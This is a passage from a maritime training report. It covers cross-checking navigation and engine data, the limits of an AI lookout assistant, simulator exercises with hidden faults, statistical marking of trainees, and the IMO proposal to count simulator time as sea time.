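The AIS comparison can also help locate the fault. If only one AIS symbol is offset from its echo, the other ship is probably broadcasting a wrong position. If all the symbols are offset by the same distance in the same direction, the officer should suspect the container ship's own receiver.

HKSOA's poster lists informing the master as the first action, ahead of taking extra position fixes. This order is sensible because the master may need several minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Meanwhile, the officer can take the autopilot out of track control, so that it stops following the false position, and steer away from the shore. The poster also suggests slowing down and posting extra lookouts. The UK Hydrographic Office advises that the ship may need to stop if the crew cannot establish where it is relative to nearby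 dangers.

### When several displays count as one

Suppose the GNSS position is wrong at one check in 1,000 and a radar fix is wrong at one check in 100. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong at one check in 100,000. If the officer instead compares displays that use the same GNSS receiver, all of them will be wrong at one check in 1,000, no matter how many there are.

With the same figures, 100,000 checks would include 100 wrong GNSS positions and 1,000 wrong radar fixes, with both wrong once. GNSS errors alone would therefore cause 99 disagreements and radar errors alone 999, so about 91% of disagreements would come from the radar fix used as the check. This may help explain why officers in the ECDIS study found position checks counterproductive, since most of the discrepancies they met could have been their own mistakes.

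Such an officer should take a second fix, using a different landmark. In the 999 cases where only the first radar fix was wrong, the second will also be wrong about 10 times. In the 99 cases where only GNSS was wrong, the second fix will be right 98 times. So if both fixes contradict the GNSS position, the odds are about 10 to 1 that GNSS is at fault. The odds are even higher if the two fixes agree with each other, because two wrong fixes would seldom put the ship in the same place.

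In an area with known interference, the first disagreement between GNSS and the officer's own fix deserves more weight. If GNSS is wrong at one in 10 checks there, GNSS errors cause about 92% of disagreements. The officer should move to safer water before taking the second fix.

All of this depends on the errors being unrelated, but an officer can link them unintentionally. An officer who uses the GNSS position to decide which headland is which may choose the wrong one because it is in the expected place, as the chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* did with the entrance buoy. If that happens one in 10 times when GNSS is wrong, both sources are wrong at about one check in 10,000, ten times as often as if the errors were unrelated. Trainees should identify a landmark by its shape, its light or its position relative to other landmarks before looking at the chart display.

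A second satellite receiver is a partial check. It would reveal a broken antenna cable on the first, but the same interference can affect both. JMIC's *Electromagnetic Interference* (2025), an advisory from a naval information centre, describes ships in the Middle East on which interference affected ECDIS, ARPA, AIS and distress radio equipment that used GPS, Galileo and GLONASS together. The UK Hydrographic Office's response plan begins with switching to a secondary position sensor, possibly another GNSS input, provided it is reliable. The crew can confirm that it is reliable only by comparing its position with one obtained without satellites.

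ARPA's place on JMIC's list may surprise trainees who have learned that radar is independent of GNSS. Radar can measure the range of a headland without GNSS, but when it is ground-stabilised it takes its speed input from GNSS, so a GNSS error can corrupt the true courses and speeds it calculates for other ships. Radar bearings also depend on the gyrocompass, which other instruments use too. Teaching trainees what each measurement depends on is safer than labelling a whole instrument independent.

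IMO expects the software on a MASS to provide indicators of task status so that crews can verify the accuracy of its output at any time. An indicator from the same software may show that a task has stopped, but crews cannot use it as an independent check on whether the task's result is correct.

### A passing distance with a margin of error

The closest point of approach (CPA) shown on a radar screen is less exact than it looks. A small error in the other ship's relative course (its direction of movement relative to one's own ship) shifts the predicted CPA by roughly the range multiplied by the sine of the error.

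If a ship is 6 miles away on a near-collision course, an error of 2 degrees in its relative course moves the predicted CPA by 6 × sin 2°, or about 0.2 miles. A displayed CPA of 0.2 miles could therefore mean a collision or a pass at 0.4 miles.

IMO's radar standard permits errors of this size. After one minute of steady tracking, it requires the relative course to be within 11 degrees and the CPA within 1 mile, with 95% probability (as reproduced in Juszkiewicz, 2016). After three minutes, the limits are 3 degrees and 0.3 miles. The MCA accordingly advises that tracking can take up to three minutes to settle and that acting earlier may carry more risk. The software also takes time to detect that the other ship has altered course, so a figure that was reliable five minutes ago may no longer be reliable.

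Suppose the master's orders require a passing distance of 1 mile. With an allowance of 0.3 miles, a displayed CPA of 1.3 miles or more is acceptable and one below 0.7 miles requires action. Between those values, the officer can keep measuring if there is time. If the ships are closing at 25 knots and will meet in about 14 minutes, they will be 1.25 miles closer after another three minutes of tracking.

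Compass bearings of the other ship's lights are an independent source for part of this. Over those three minutes, as the range falls from 6 miles to 4.75, the bearing of a ship that will pass 1 mile away changes by about 2.5 degrees. The bearing changes by half a degree for a ship that will pass 0.2 miles away, and doesn't change for a ship on a collision course. An officer can see a change of 2.5 degrees but will struggle to tell half a degree from none. Bearings can confirm that a ship will pass well clear, but they cannot show in time that a very close pass will be safe. The officer should treat a displayed CPA of 0.2 miles as a collision course and act on it.

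Before cross-checking data, an officer has to know whether a figure on the screen comes from radar or AIS. Many radars also display AIS data, and the MCA warns officers to check that they have selected the radar's own figures for a ship. UK policy is that officers must not rely on AIS alone to avoid collisions.

### Warnings, and contacts with no warning

The AI lookout assistant poses a different problem, because it produces hundreds of outputs and nearly all of them are right. Suppose it classifies 1,000 contacts, 10 of which are dangerous. It detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly warns about 5% of the others. On average, the results are:

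| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| "Routine" label | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |

Only about 16% of the warnings are true, so about five out of six will seem to waste the officer's time. The warnings are still worth investigating, because an officer who takes half a minute to check each contact will find a dangerous one for about every three minutes of checking.

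About one "routine" label in 1,900 is wrong. At half a minute per check, an officer would need nearly 16 hours on average to find one missed danger. An officer who carefully checked 1,000 routine labels would have a 59% chance of finding no mistakes and could reasonably conclude that the assistant never misses anything. Officers learn about false alarms from experience because they meet them every watch, but they learn hardly anything about misses this way. When the assistant misses a dangerous contact, the other vessel may turn away and nobody will know about the mistake.

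Checking labels at random is therefore a poor use of time. Suppose the radar predicts that 100 of the 941 routine contacts will pass within a mile, and that any missed danger is among them. Checking only those 100 raises the chance that each check finds it from one in 1,900 to one in 200. The officer can narrow the search further by focusing on small or faint contacts.

Officers should scan the horizon and the unprocessed radar picture before looking at the assistant's screen, so that they can find boats the software missed. If they start with the screen, they tend to focus on what the software has already marked. Instructors can teach this sequence by having trainees report what they see before the assistant's screen is switched on.

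Several alarms can also come from one event, as the MCA notes in its advice on alarm fatigue. When a GNSS signal fails, the chart display, AIS and autopilot may all sound alarms within seconds. Because these alarms all come from one receiver losing its signal, they count as a single piece of evidence. An officer who silences the first without reading it may silence the rest the same way.

### A machinery reading that stays normal

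In this invented engine-room example, the software indicates that there is no problem when there is one.

A six-cylinder engine has a temperature sensor in each cylinder's exhaust. All six show about 355°C, and the monitoring software reports "normal". The duty engineer notices that the exhaust entering the turbocharger, where the gas from all six cylinders mixes, has risen from 400°C to 410°C at the same engine load.

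The readings can't all be right. If one of the six cylinders runs 60 degrees hotter and the gas flows are equal, the mixture warms by 60 ÷ 6, or 10 degrees. Warmer engine-room air could also heat the mixture, but it would raise all six cylinder readings. Either one cylinder sensor is reading too low or the turbocharger sensor is reading too high.

The claim to check is that no cylinder is overheating. The control-room screen, the trend graph and the software's diagnosis all depend on the same six sensors, so agreement among the three proves little. Each cylinder also has a thermometer in a separate pocket, which the engineer can read only by walking to the engine. At cylinder 4, the thermometer shows 415°C and the screen shows 355°C. That 60-degree difference exceeds the 15 degrees above which a difference is significant under the standing orders.

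The thermometer could be faulty, but the turbocharger reading supports it, because one cylinder running 60 degrees hotter would explain how much warmer the mixture is. The engineer tells the bridge and asks for less power. This protects the engine if cylinder 4 really is hot, and it tests the sensor. A working sensor should show a lower temperature as the load falls, so if the reading stays at 355°C, the sensor has probably failed.

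The officer on the bridge has to decide when to slow down. If the ship is turning in a narrow channel, the officer may need full power for another two minutes, and the engineer should say how long the engine can safely run at that power.

Software trained on patterns of normal running may be especially poor at detecting a stuck sensor, because the sensor produces a steady value within the usual range. To catch the fault, either the software or the engineer has to check whether the reading changes with the load. Trainees who have practised only with alarms may never make this check, because nothing on the screen gives them a reason to leave the control room.

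### When a check is worth its time

No crew can apply all six steps to every output. A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the attention.

Suppose the GNSS position of the container ship near the coast is dangerously wrong at one check in 1,000, and a radar fix reveals nine in 10 of these errors. Suppose also that one in 20 undetected errors leads to a grounding that costs $7 million. Detecting an error then avoids an average loss of $350,000, so each radar fix is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $350,000, or $315.

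The main risk of taking a fix is that the officer misses something during those two minutes. Suppose that in light traffic the distraction has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $7 million collision. The expected cost is $70, and the fix is worthwhile. In heavy traffic the chance might be one in 10,000, which raises the expected cost to $700, and the fix is no longer worthwhile.

An officer in heavy traffic should choose a quicker check. Glancing at a parallel index line takes five seconds, which costs about $29 at the same rate. If the glance catches only six in ten errors, because it can't detect errors in the ship's position along its route, it is still worth $210. The formula also leaves out the benefit of practice. The MCA recommends practising parallel indexing on easy coastal passages in clear weather, so that officers can use it confidently in worse conditions.

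In mid-ocean, an uncaught error might lead to a grounding one time in 100,000. At that rate, a radar fix would be worth about six cents, even if there were land within range to take it from.

Nobody knows these probabilities well, and an officer on watch has no time to multiply them. The calculation is more useful for writing passage plans and standing orders, because differences between situations are often larger than the uncertainty in any one figure. Interference makes the largest difference. If it raises the chance of error from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the coastal fix becomes 100 times as valuable.

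Interference also comes in clusters. RICS's update for surveyors, *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026), reports 1,735 events affecting 655 vessels in the Gulf since the start of the Iran conflict, each typically lasting three to four hours. Fifty clean checks in the Atlantic are little evidence that the next check, in the Gulf, will be clean, and an officer who has just found one false position should expect more. The UK Hydrographic Office advises navigators to identify areas of likely interference when they plan the voyage, and the plan can also schedule more frequent checks in those areas.

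On watch, an officer can use simple triggers instead of the arithmetic. The officer checks the position before a turn near danger, on entering an area with reported interference, after any change of steering mode and before starting paperwork. The officer also checks after any unexplained reading, even if no alarm has sounded.

### Checking at the expense of the lookout

A second check soon after the first is much less useful, because a new error has had little time to develop. In the drift example, taking a fix every 6 minutes instead of every 15 reduces the largest undetected error by about 0.08 miles, but the extra fixes take another 12 minutes of every hour.

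At 15 knots a ship covers half a mile in two minutes, the time an officer needs to take a radar fix. If an unlit wooden boat becomes visible at half a mile just after the officer starts a fix, the officer may look up too late to avoid it. An officer who takes a fix every 6 minutes spends a third of the watch looking down at the radar. A separate lookout reduces the danger, but the officer still has to judge what the lookout reports and decide whether to turn.

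Too much checking can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The MCA attributes some accidents to officers who relied on electronic aids instead of keeping a proper visual lookout, and an officer who spends the watch comparing screens is also neglecting that lookout. An examiner who rewards every extra comparison will encourage this. When examiners mark unprompted position checks, for example, a trainee who takes twice as many fixes as the passage plan requires should gain no marks for the extra fixes and should lose marks for reporting a nearby boat late.

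When two checks are about equally good, officers should prefer the one that keeps them looking outside. On a clear night, a compass bearing of a lighthouse takes about as long as a radar fix but keeps the officer facing the sea.

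## Running and marking simulator exercises with hidden faults

An officer who can recite a checking routine in class may not use it on a busy watch when nobody has mentioned a fault. Instructors can test this with fault injection, which means introducing a fault into a simulator exercise to see whether trainees notice and how they respond. Setting the fault takes seconds, but it is harder to make the exercise fair and to mark trainees who rightly accept a sound output as carefully as those who reject a bad one.

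### Building an exercise

Instructors who define the outcome they want to see before choosing a fault are less likely to pick one because it is dramatic. If a college wants to know whether trainees notice a slow position error, the outcome is that they report it while there is still time to turn away from danger. A sudden loss of steering is easy to stage, but trainees notice it at once, so it tests their emergency response and reveals little about how they monitor equipment.

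In the scenario, the trainee takes the container ship north at 15 knots at night, with the autopilot in track control. Shallow water runs parallel to the planned route, 0.75 nautical miles to the west, and the chart warns of strong, variable currents. The passage plan requires a radar fix every 6 minutes and defines a difference of 0.2 miles between the fix and the GNSS position as significant. The trainee also has to avoid two ships, fill in a logbook and answer radio calls from a port authority. Without this extra work, the exercise would repeat the laboratory condition in which people only had to watch the automation and easily caught its failures.

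The college can use a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a whole bridge and the view from it, or desktop computers. Costa, Weber and colleagues, in *Proceedings of Ergoship 2019* (2019), point out that how much trainees learn depends more on the objectives and how instructors use the simulator than on its realism. Desktops are good enough for comparing a radar range with a chart display, and they let a whole class practise at once. A full bridge is better if trainees need to find the error by looking out of the window or divide their attention between instruments several steps apart.

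The fault begins just after a fix, when the GNSS position starts to slide east at 3 knots. The autopilot turns the ship about 12 degrees to the west to keep the displayed position on the route, and the ship reaches the shallows after 15 minutes. If turning away takes 2 minutes, the trainee has 13 minutes to report the problem.

The instructor should then work out whether a trainee who does everything right would pass. The next fix starts at minute 6, when the error is 0.3 miles, and takes 2 minutes, so a trainee who follows the plan discovers the error by minute 8. If the plan called for a fix every 15 minutes, the same trainee would not discover it until minute 17, after the ship had reached the shallows, and would fail despite following the plan.

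Trainees must also be able to detect the fault from another source on the bridge. The instructor should try the exercise first to confirm that the simulator feeds the false position to the chart display, AIS and autopilot but does not shift the radar echoes. If the echoes shift too, trainees who take careful radar fixes will find that they match the false position. They will then run aground and may conclude that checking is pointless.

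### Whether to warn the trainees

A specific warning, such as "the GNSS will fail today", suits a first session, when trainees are still learning to compare a fix with the display. Instructors cannot use it to test whether trainees would notice the failure unprompted.

Instructors see trainees' everyday habits best when they give no warning of a hidden fault, but this works only about once, because the first group tells the second. Trainees may also resent failing a test because of a fault they had no reason to expect.

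For most colleges, the best choice is to warn trainees at the start of the course that equipment may be faulty in any session. This is honest and does not reveal when a fault will occur or what it will be. The warning probably still makes trainees more alert than they would be at sea, so colleges should expect detection rates to be higher in the simulator than on a ship.

### Running it without giving hints

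The instructor usually plays the master, the duty engineer and the other ships, and can give the fault away by pausing or asking "Are you sure?" Scripted replies help prevent this. For example, when the trainee calls the master, the instructor can ask "What have you checked?" whether or not there is a fault.

*Seeking the Best Practices of Assessment in Maritime Simulator Training* (Tusher, Nazir and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of how instructors assess seafarers on simulators. In one, instructors corrected some students during the exercise but not others, so the marks may not have been fair. Hints are useful while trainees are learning, but in a marked run either everybody should get the same hint at the same minute or nobody should get one. *Simulated Voyages* (US National Academies, 1996) makes a similar distinction, using the word "assessment" only for tests against set criteria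 for a licence or certificate.

The instructor also has to decide when to end the exercise. Stopping at minute 13 saves time, but the instructor then can't tell a trainee who was about to find the error from one who had no idea. Tusher and colleagues raise this problem about a study that timed reactions to an autopilot failure, where participants might have corrected the situation if the exercise had lasted longer. Letting the ship run aground is memorable, but some trainees may remember their embarrassment better than what the radar showed. Freezing the simulation at minute 15 avoids the grounding and still lets the instructor distinguish trainees who find the error late from those who miss it.

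### Debriefing

The debrief should begin before the instructor reveals whether there was a fault, because clues the trainees ignored will seem obvious once they know the answer. Each trainee writes down where the ship was at minutes 5 and 10, and what evidence they had at the time.

Trainees can then use the simulator's log to correct their memories. Costa and colleagues describe one way of doing this, used with 32 students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. After each of four ship-handling exercises on a web-based simulator, the students studied graphs of their own run and wrote a short analysis, and the instructors commented where needed. These exercises had no hidden faults, but the method would suit exercises that do. A plot of the true track beside the displayed one, with each fix marked, would show trainees when they first had evidence of the fault.

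Written analysis makes every trainee think and gives the instructor something to mark. Group discussion is quicker and lets trainees hear how others found the error, but confident speakers can dominate it. A college with enough time can have trainees write first and discuss their answers afterwards.

Trainees may have missed the fault for different reasons, and telling them to be more vigilant would help none of them. One never took the fix and needs practice at keeping to the plan under pressure. Another took it from the wrong headland and needs more work on identifying landmarks. A third saw a difference of 0.3 miles and blamed the current, although a current cannot make a correct GNSS position disagree with a correct fix. A fourth suspected the GNSS but said nothing.

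### Sessions in which the system is right

Once trainees have practised with a GNSS drift, a drifting gyrocompass, as in the Newcastle experiment, is a better test of whether they have learned to look for an independent source. A second GNSS drift would show only whether they remember to take radar ranges. When the gyrocompass drifts, GNSS and radar ranges are both correct and agree with each other, so trainees have to think of the magnetic compass. Trials are needed to find out whether practice with one fault prepares people for another, but a college can at least check its own trainees this way.

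A series of well-built exercises can still teach bad habits. If every session contains a fault, trainees learn to search until they find it and then relax, which prepares them poorly for months of watches without one. If the fault is always the same, they learn only to spot that fault. If the instructor praises every challenge to the equipment, they learn that challenging it is always the safe answer, and may distrust all of it at sea.

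Colleges therefore need sessions in which the system is right, and some of these should look just as suspicious as the faulty ones. Here is a possible series:

| Session | What the trainee sees | What is true | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ship heads 12 degrees west of its course | The GNSS position is false | Takes a fix, leaves track control and turns away from the shallows |
| 2 | The same | A real 3-knot current is setting the ship east | Takes a fix, finds that GNSS is right and carries on |
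| 3 | The ship leaves its route with the heading display at 000° | The gyrocompass is drifting | Checks the magnetic compass and steers by it |
| 4 | The AI lookout assistant warns of a boat that the trainee cannot see | An unlit boat is there | Searches with radar and binoculars, and keeps clear |
| 5 | Nothing unusual | All the equipment works | Makes the planned checks and keeps a good lookout |
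| 6 | The AI assistant labels a contact "routine" | The contact is on a collision course | Takes bearings and alters course early |

The first two sessions look identical on every display that uses GNSS. Trainees who take a fix will get both right, but those who rely on having learned that a 12-degree difference means false GNSS will get the second one wrong. Instructors should change the order of the sessions for each group, because trainees talk to each other. Afterwards, they should also tell trainees that half the sessions had faults to give them practice, and that faults are much rarer at sea.

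### A proposed drill for AI summaries

In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (November 2026), the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky proposes a shorter exercise that doesn't need a moving ship. A watchkeeping assistant gives a reassuring summary of a developing situation, then the instructor supplies a conflicting observation from a separate source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding which to believe. Tsipursky was responding to a Maritime Executive report that described AI lookout assistants as a training aid. He worries that officers may get used to the software's conclusions and lose practice in working out how it reached them.

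He suggests that instructors examine four things, which the table below presents as questions. In this invented example, the assistant labels a contact "fishing vessel, routine" and predicts that it will pass 1.2 miles away. The instructor then adds that the lookout has watched a white light for three minutes and that its compass bearing has not changed.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What does the summary actually claim? | A tracked contact will pass at 1.2 miles if neither ship changes course or speed |
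| Which observations would confirm or contradict it? | The contact's radar range and bearing, and more compass bearings of the light |
| What is still unknown? | Whether the light and the contact are the same vessel |
| When should the master hear about it? | Now, because the standing orders say to call if a bearing stays steady |

Tsipursky calls the exercise hypothetical and reports no trial of it, so it is a reasonable proposal but not yet an established method. He leaves it to qualified mariners to decide whether a scenario is realistic and when a trainee should call for help.

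Because the instructor hands the conflict to the trainee, the drill can test how well someone reasons about a discrepancy but not whether they would have noticed it. It could also breed distrust if the AI summary is always the one at fault, so the separate observation should be mistaken in half the cases, for example because the lookout was watching a light on the shore. However, an instructor can run a case at a table in a few minutes, which helps a college that needs many cases to score judgment numerically.

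### Marking with numbers

Suppose two trainees each judge 20 outputs, 10 faulty and 10 sound. A "challenge" means rejecting an output. Checking an output and then accepting it does not count, because otherwise a careful trainee would lose marks for checking.

| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs challenged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sound outputs challenged | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
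| Correct decisions | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A challenges nearly everything, so a challenge from A is weak evidence of a fault. An examiner who counted only the faults caught would still rank A first.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say "fault". It assumes that every output seems more or less suspicious to the trainee. Faulty outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the trainee challenges anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

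d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. Spreadsheets usually provide it as NORM.S.INV. For A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. For B, it is 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80. Someone who challenges at random scores about 0, however often they challenge.

B missed three faults and A missed only one, and a single missed fault can sink a ship. But B could catch more by challenging outputs more readily. In this model, if B did so enough to catch 9 of the 10 faults, B would also challenge about 3 sound outputs, compared with A's 8. An instructor can ask B to be more cautious near danger. If A simply challenges less often, A will miss more faults, so A has to learn to tell good outputs from bad ones.

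The difference would be larger at sea, where faults are rare. Suppose one output in 100 is faulty and both trainees keep the same rates. Over 1,000 outputs, A would make 801 challenges, 9 of them correct, and B would make 106, 7 of them correct. Most of B's challenges would still be mistaken, but a master could tolerate them for much longer. Both trainees would probably challenge less often at sea, because people tend to want stronger evidence of a fault when faults are uncommon.

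A perfect score needs a small correction, because z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each count of challenges and 1 to each total, so 10 of 10 becomes 10.5 of 11. A trainee who makes no mistakes then scores about 3.4. The college has to apply the correction to everyone, which lowers A's score to about 0.3 and B's to about 1.6.

### Why 20 cases are only a start

With only 10 cases of each kind, luck has a large effect on the scores. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 3.1 for B's sensitivity (d′) and about −0.9 to 1.8 for A's. The difference between the two trainees is not statistically significant, so an examiner who failed A and passed B on d′ alone would be relying on weak evidence.

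Some of the raw counts are more informative, such as the 8 sound outputs that A challenged against B's 1. If both trainees were equally inclined to challenge sound outputs, a gap at least this wide would arise only about one time in 180 (by Fisher's exact test). The 20 cases are therefore enough to justify telling A to stop rejecting good outputs, but too few to measure precisely how well either trainee judges.

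Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. Eighty full simulator runs for each trainee are not feasible, but 80 table-top cases at three minutes each take four hours, which a college could spread over a term. It could then keep the full simulator for a few runs that test whether trainees notice a fault unprompted. A college that wants to assess its course rather than individual trainees can also pool results, since 30 trainees with 20 cases each provide 600 decisions. For both purposes, all trainees should get cases of similar difficulty, or the scores will partly reflect how hard their cases were.

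### Scoring reasoning, speed and escalation

A trainee can reject a false position for a bad reason, such as never trusting GNSS, so the instructor has to ask why the trainee rejected it. Tusher and colleagues list several established methods, including asking set questions at each step of a task and altering a key piece of information in a familiar task, which is similar to introducing a hidden fault.

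Instructors can freeze the simulator to ask their questions or wait until the end. In an engine-room study that the reviewers describe, researchers froze the simulation several times to find out what participants knew about the situation. Freezing gives trainees less time to forget or improve their reasons, but the interruption may suggest that something is wrong, so instructors who use it should also freeze sessions without faults. For most courses, asking right after the exercise is simpler.

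Tsipursky's four questions can serve as a marking scheme, with 0 points for a wrong or missing answer, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a complete one. A trainee who rejects the false position out of habit scores a hit but perhaps only 1 point out of 8 for reasoning. Another who finds the difference, doubts the fix, takes a second fix and reports at minute 14, a minute too late, might get 7. If the college combined detection and reasoning into one mark, the two could score the same, although the first needs to learn how the equipment works and the second needs to work faster.

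To mark speed, the instructor can give full marks for reports made by the time a trainee following the plan would know of the fault, and none for reports made after the deadline. In the GNSS exercise, these times are minutes 8 and 13. Between them, a report at minute t scores 100 × (13 − t) ÷ 5, so a report at minute 10.5 scores 50. The comparison is fair only if the fault starts just after a fix for every trainee. Otherwise, some will score higher because their next fix was due sooner.

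Trainees who never notice the fault have no detection time, so an average that leaves them out is misleading. If three trainees report the fault at minutes 7, 8 and 9 and two never do, the average of 8 minutes looks excellent. The college should state that three of the five reported the fault before the deadline.

A trainee may notice a fault some time before reporting it, so the instructor should record both times. Christie (2026), in *Maritime Training*, describes an officer who sees the ship drifting towards the edge of its track but hesitates to speak because the master is busy with the pilot. Christie's firm sells training in such skills, but the delay is real, and the instructor can measure it easily if the trainee says or does something on noticing the fault. A long delay may reflect a junior officer's reluctance to speak, which better instrument skills will not fix. The instructor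 can also mark whether the trainee reports observations before suggesting a cause.

Instructors should mark communication and navigation together, so that a clear, confident report of the wrong position does not earn high marks for communication. Charlott Sellberg of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues, who studied bridge simulator training, found that technical and non-technical skills are closely intertwined.

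### How well assessors agree

Two assessors can watch the same run and give different marks. Øvergård, Nazir and Solberg (2017), in *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation*, made 20 simulated voyages through the Oslo fjord, some deliberately poor, and had experts rank them. Two experts provided one ranking, and a third independently provided another. The two rankings correlated at 0.815 (95% range 0.54 to 0.94), where 1 would be perfect agreement.

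That is only limited reassurance, because the experts ranked printed images of the routes rather than judging a live session in which a trainee hesitates, mutters and changes their mind. Ranking is also easier than deciding who passes, because a strict assessor and a lenient one can put trainees in the same order and still set different pass marks.

Scoring by computer avoids some of this inconsistency but can miss important things. Øvergård and colleagues also tested a simple program that gave points for distance from land, other ships and floating objects, depth under the keel and the angle of approach to the dock. Its ranking matched the experts' rankings less closely than those matched each other. Both expert rankings put one route 15th of the 20, while the program put it second. A college can safely use the log to mark timings and distances, but needs a person to judge whether a manoeuvre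 made sense.

The review by Tusher and colleagues includes a computer-aided checklist for ship's pilots. Assessors using the checklist reached only "fair" agreement about teamwork, and it could not remove their biases because it still depended on human observation. The reviewers also warn that instructors may build scenarios around their own careers. For instance, an instructor from cargo ships may set a test that poorly suits someone training for passenger ships.

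Percentage agreement makes two assessors' marking look more consistent than it is, because they sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each assessor passes 16 of 20 trainees, and they agree on 16 of the 20. If each had picked 16 trainees to pass at random, they would still have agreed on 68% of trainees on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that allows for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the six trainees who failed with at least one assessor, only two failed with both.

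Evidence from healthcare suggests that colleges should test their assessors as well. Samantha Eve Smith and colleagues studied a marking scheme for pharmacists' behaviour in simulations and found acceptable agreement among experienced teachers. All nine of these teachers completed the assessment, compared with 6 of 13 assessors who were closer to the trainees' own level. A maritime college could have each new assessor mark the same few recordings as an experienced colleague and discuss the differences before the new assessor's marks count.

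### The proposal to count simulator time as sea time

Simulators may soon take a larger share of officers' training. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) reports that an IMO working group provisionally agreed in early March 2026 to let simulator training ashore replace up to three of the 12 months of sea service that candidates in an approved programme need for a first deck certificate. The change would also apply to engineers and electro-technical officers. More than 37 flag states supported it. When the review resumes in spring 2027, the group is due to settle which types of simulator will qualify and how much simulator time will replace a given period at sea. IMO expects to adopt the full package in late 2030.

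In 2020, Britain approved a trial of the Dutch model, in which 10 days on a simulator replace 30 days at sea (Nautilus International, *UK green lights simulator training for sea time reductions*, 2020). At that rate, 30 simulator days would replace about three months at sea. The British trial kept the minimum of six months' watchkeeping at sea.

Supporters of exchanging some sea time for simulator time argue that cadets can spend a whole voyage without meeting the situations they most need to practise. The Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/HTW 12 (London, 23-27 February 2026)* (2025) contains a draft submission by EU states that makes this point and adds that simulators allow more uniform assessment. The submission presents the exchange as optional and always combined with time at sea. Nautilus International reported that British cadets who backed the 10-day course in 2021 also mentioned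 better debriefing. The case for simulators is especially strong for hidden faults, because no responsible master would give a cadet a false position when the ship is near rocks.

Ships also have too few training places for cadets. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Sounds Alarm Over Shortage of Training Berths for Future Seafarers*, reports that cadets in many developing countries finish their studies ashore and then wait years for a placement. IMO's scheme placed 19 cadets in its pilot phase and aims to place at least 30 more in the next. The shortage explains the pressure to find a substitute for training at sea, but it is not evidence that simulator training is as good.

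India objected for this reason. Its delegation said in a statement annexed to IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* that there was no robust evidence for cutting the 12 months, though it would accept simulator time as part of the alternative 36-month route. It also noted that STCW already lets governments approve equivalent arrangements. The EU draft attaches a list of evidence, but much of it concerns learning theory, flight simulators or drone pilots. At least three titles deal directly with simulator and sea time for seafarers, one of them from 1994.

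The Maritime Professional Council of the UK doubts that simulators can reproduce accumulated fatigue, real accountability or the gradual development of a "seaman's eye". It also fears that they will make new officers overconfident, according to Sea and Job. Fatigue and accountability affect checking, so a trainee who takes every fix in a 40-minute exercise may not do so in the fourth month of a contract. A seafarer who wrote to CHIRP, a confidential safety reporting programme, welcomed more simulator practice in avoiding collisions, but not if it reduced time on board.

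The officers' union Nautilus International takes a middle position. *Members speak up on STCW* (Appleton, 2026) reports that members at a February 2026 forum broadly accepted a limited allowance on full-mission simulators, if it exposed trainees to situations they would be unlikely to meet at sea. But at IMO, delegates quickly agreed to cut sea time and then debated by how much. *Tales from the international training review* (Robinson, 2026) quotes the union's representative as calling this "putting the cart before the horse". He wanted delegates to define good simulator training first.

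The shipowners' association BIMCO points out in *HTW 12* (2026) that some governments already accept simulator time without common criteria. Rejecting the proposal would therefore not preserve a uniform 12 months, and common limits could make the practice safer. The case for the full three months is weaker, because nobody has shown that officers trained this way keep watch as safely. Meanwhile, colleges can add ten days of exercises to the existing 12 months.

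More simulator time would not necessarily mean more practice with hidden faults. The EU draft calls for supervised, assessed and documented training in a watch officer's duties, but its proposed wording doesn't mention automation failures. A college could spend the whole simulator allowance on ship handling and never show a cadet a false position. The union's members wanted STCW to specify the scenarios, and governments could still do that when they work out the details in 2027.

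## What trials show about whether the training works

Trainees who practise finding hidden faults will almost certainly get better at those exercises. A college also needs to know whether they would catch a different fault months later without being prompted to look for one, and whether they would avoid intervening when the system is working properly. Trials with seafarers, naval officers and students each provide part of the answer. A college should give more weight to trials whose tasks more closely resemble keeping a watch.

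### A five-minute video before a watch

Newcastle University researchers followed their earlier gyrocompass experiments with a trial of training, described in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025). The participants were 60 men, 30 of them qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least 12 months at sea. Each saw a five-minute video just before keeping a 30-minute watch in a bridge simulator. Half the officers and half the cadets saw a video on behaviour, which explained complacency, automation bias and situational awareness (knowing what is happening around the ship and what is likely to happen next). The others saw a technical video on how autopilots, ECDIS and radar might develop for autonomous ships.

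The simulated ship was heading west on autopilot with one other vessel nearby. Participants had a workbook to fill in, and alarms sounded every five minutes to imitate a real bridge. After 12.5 minutes the gyrocompass began to drift, and the autopilot turned the ship to port by 1 degree a minute while the display still showed 270°. A second gyrocompass on the bridge worked correctly. An alarm sounded 12.5 minutes into the drift to show that the ship had left its track, and the exercise ended five minutes later.

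Fifteen of the 30 people who had seen the behavioural video noticed the fault, compared with 3 of the 30 who had seen the technical one. A gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in 660 (by Fisher's exact test). Half of the 18 noticed only after the alarm. The published percentages imply these counts for each rank, assuming that the researchers swapped two group labels in one sentence, where the figures are otherwise impossible:

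| Video | Qualified officers who noticed | Cadets who noticed |
|---|---|---|
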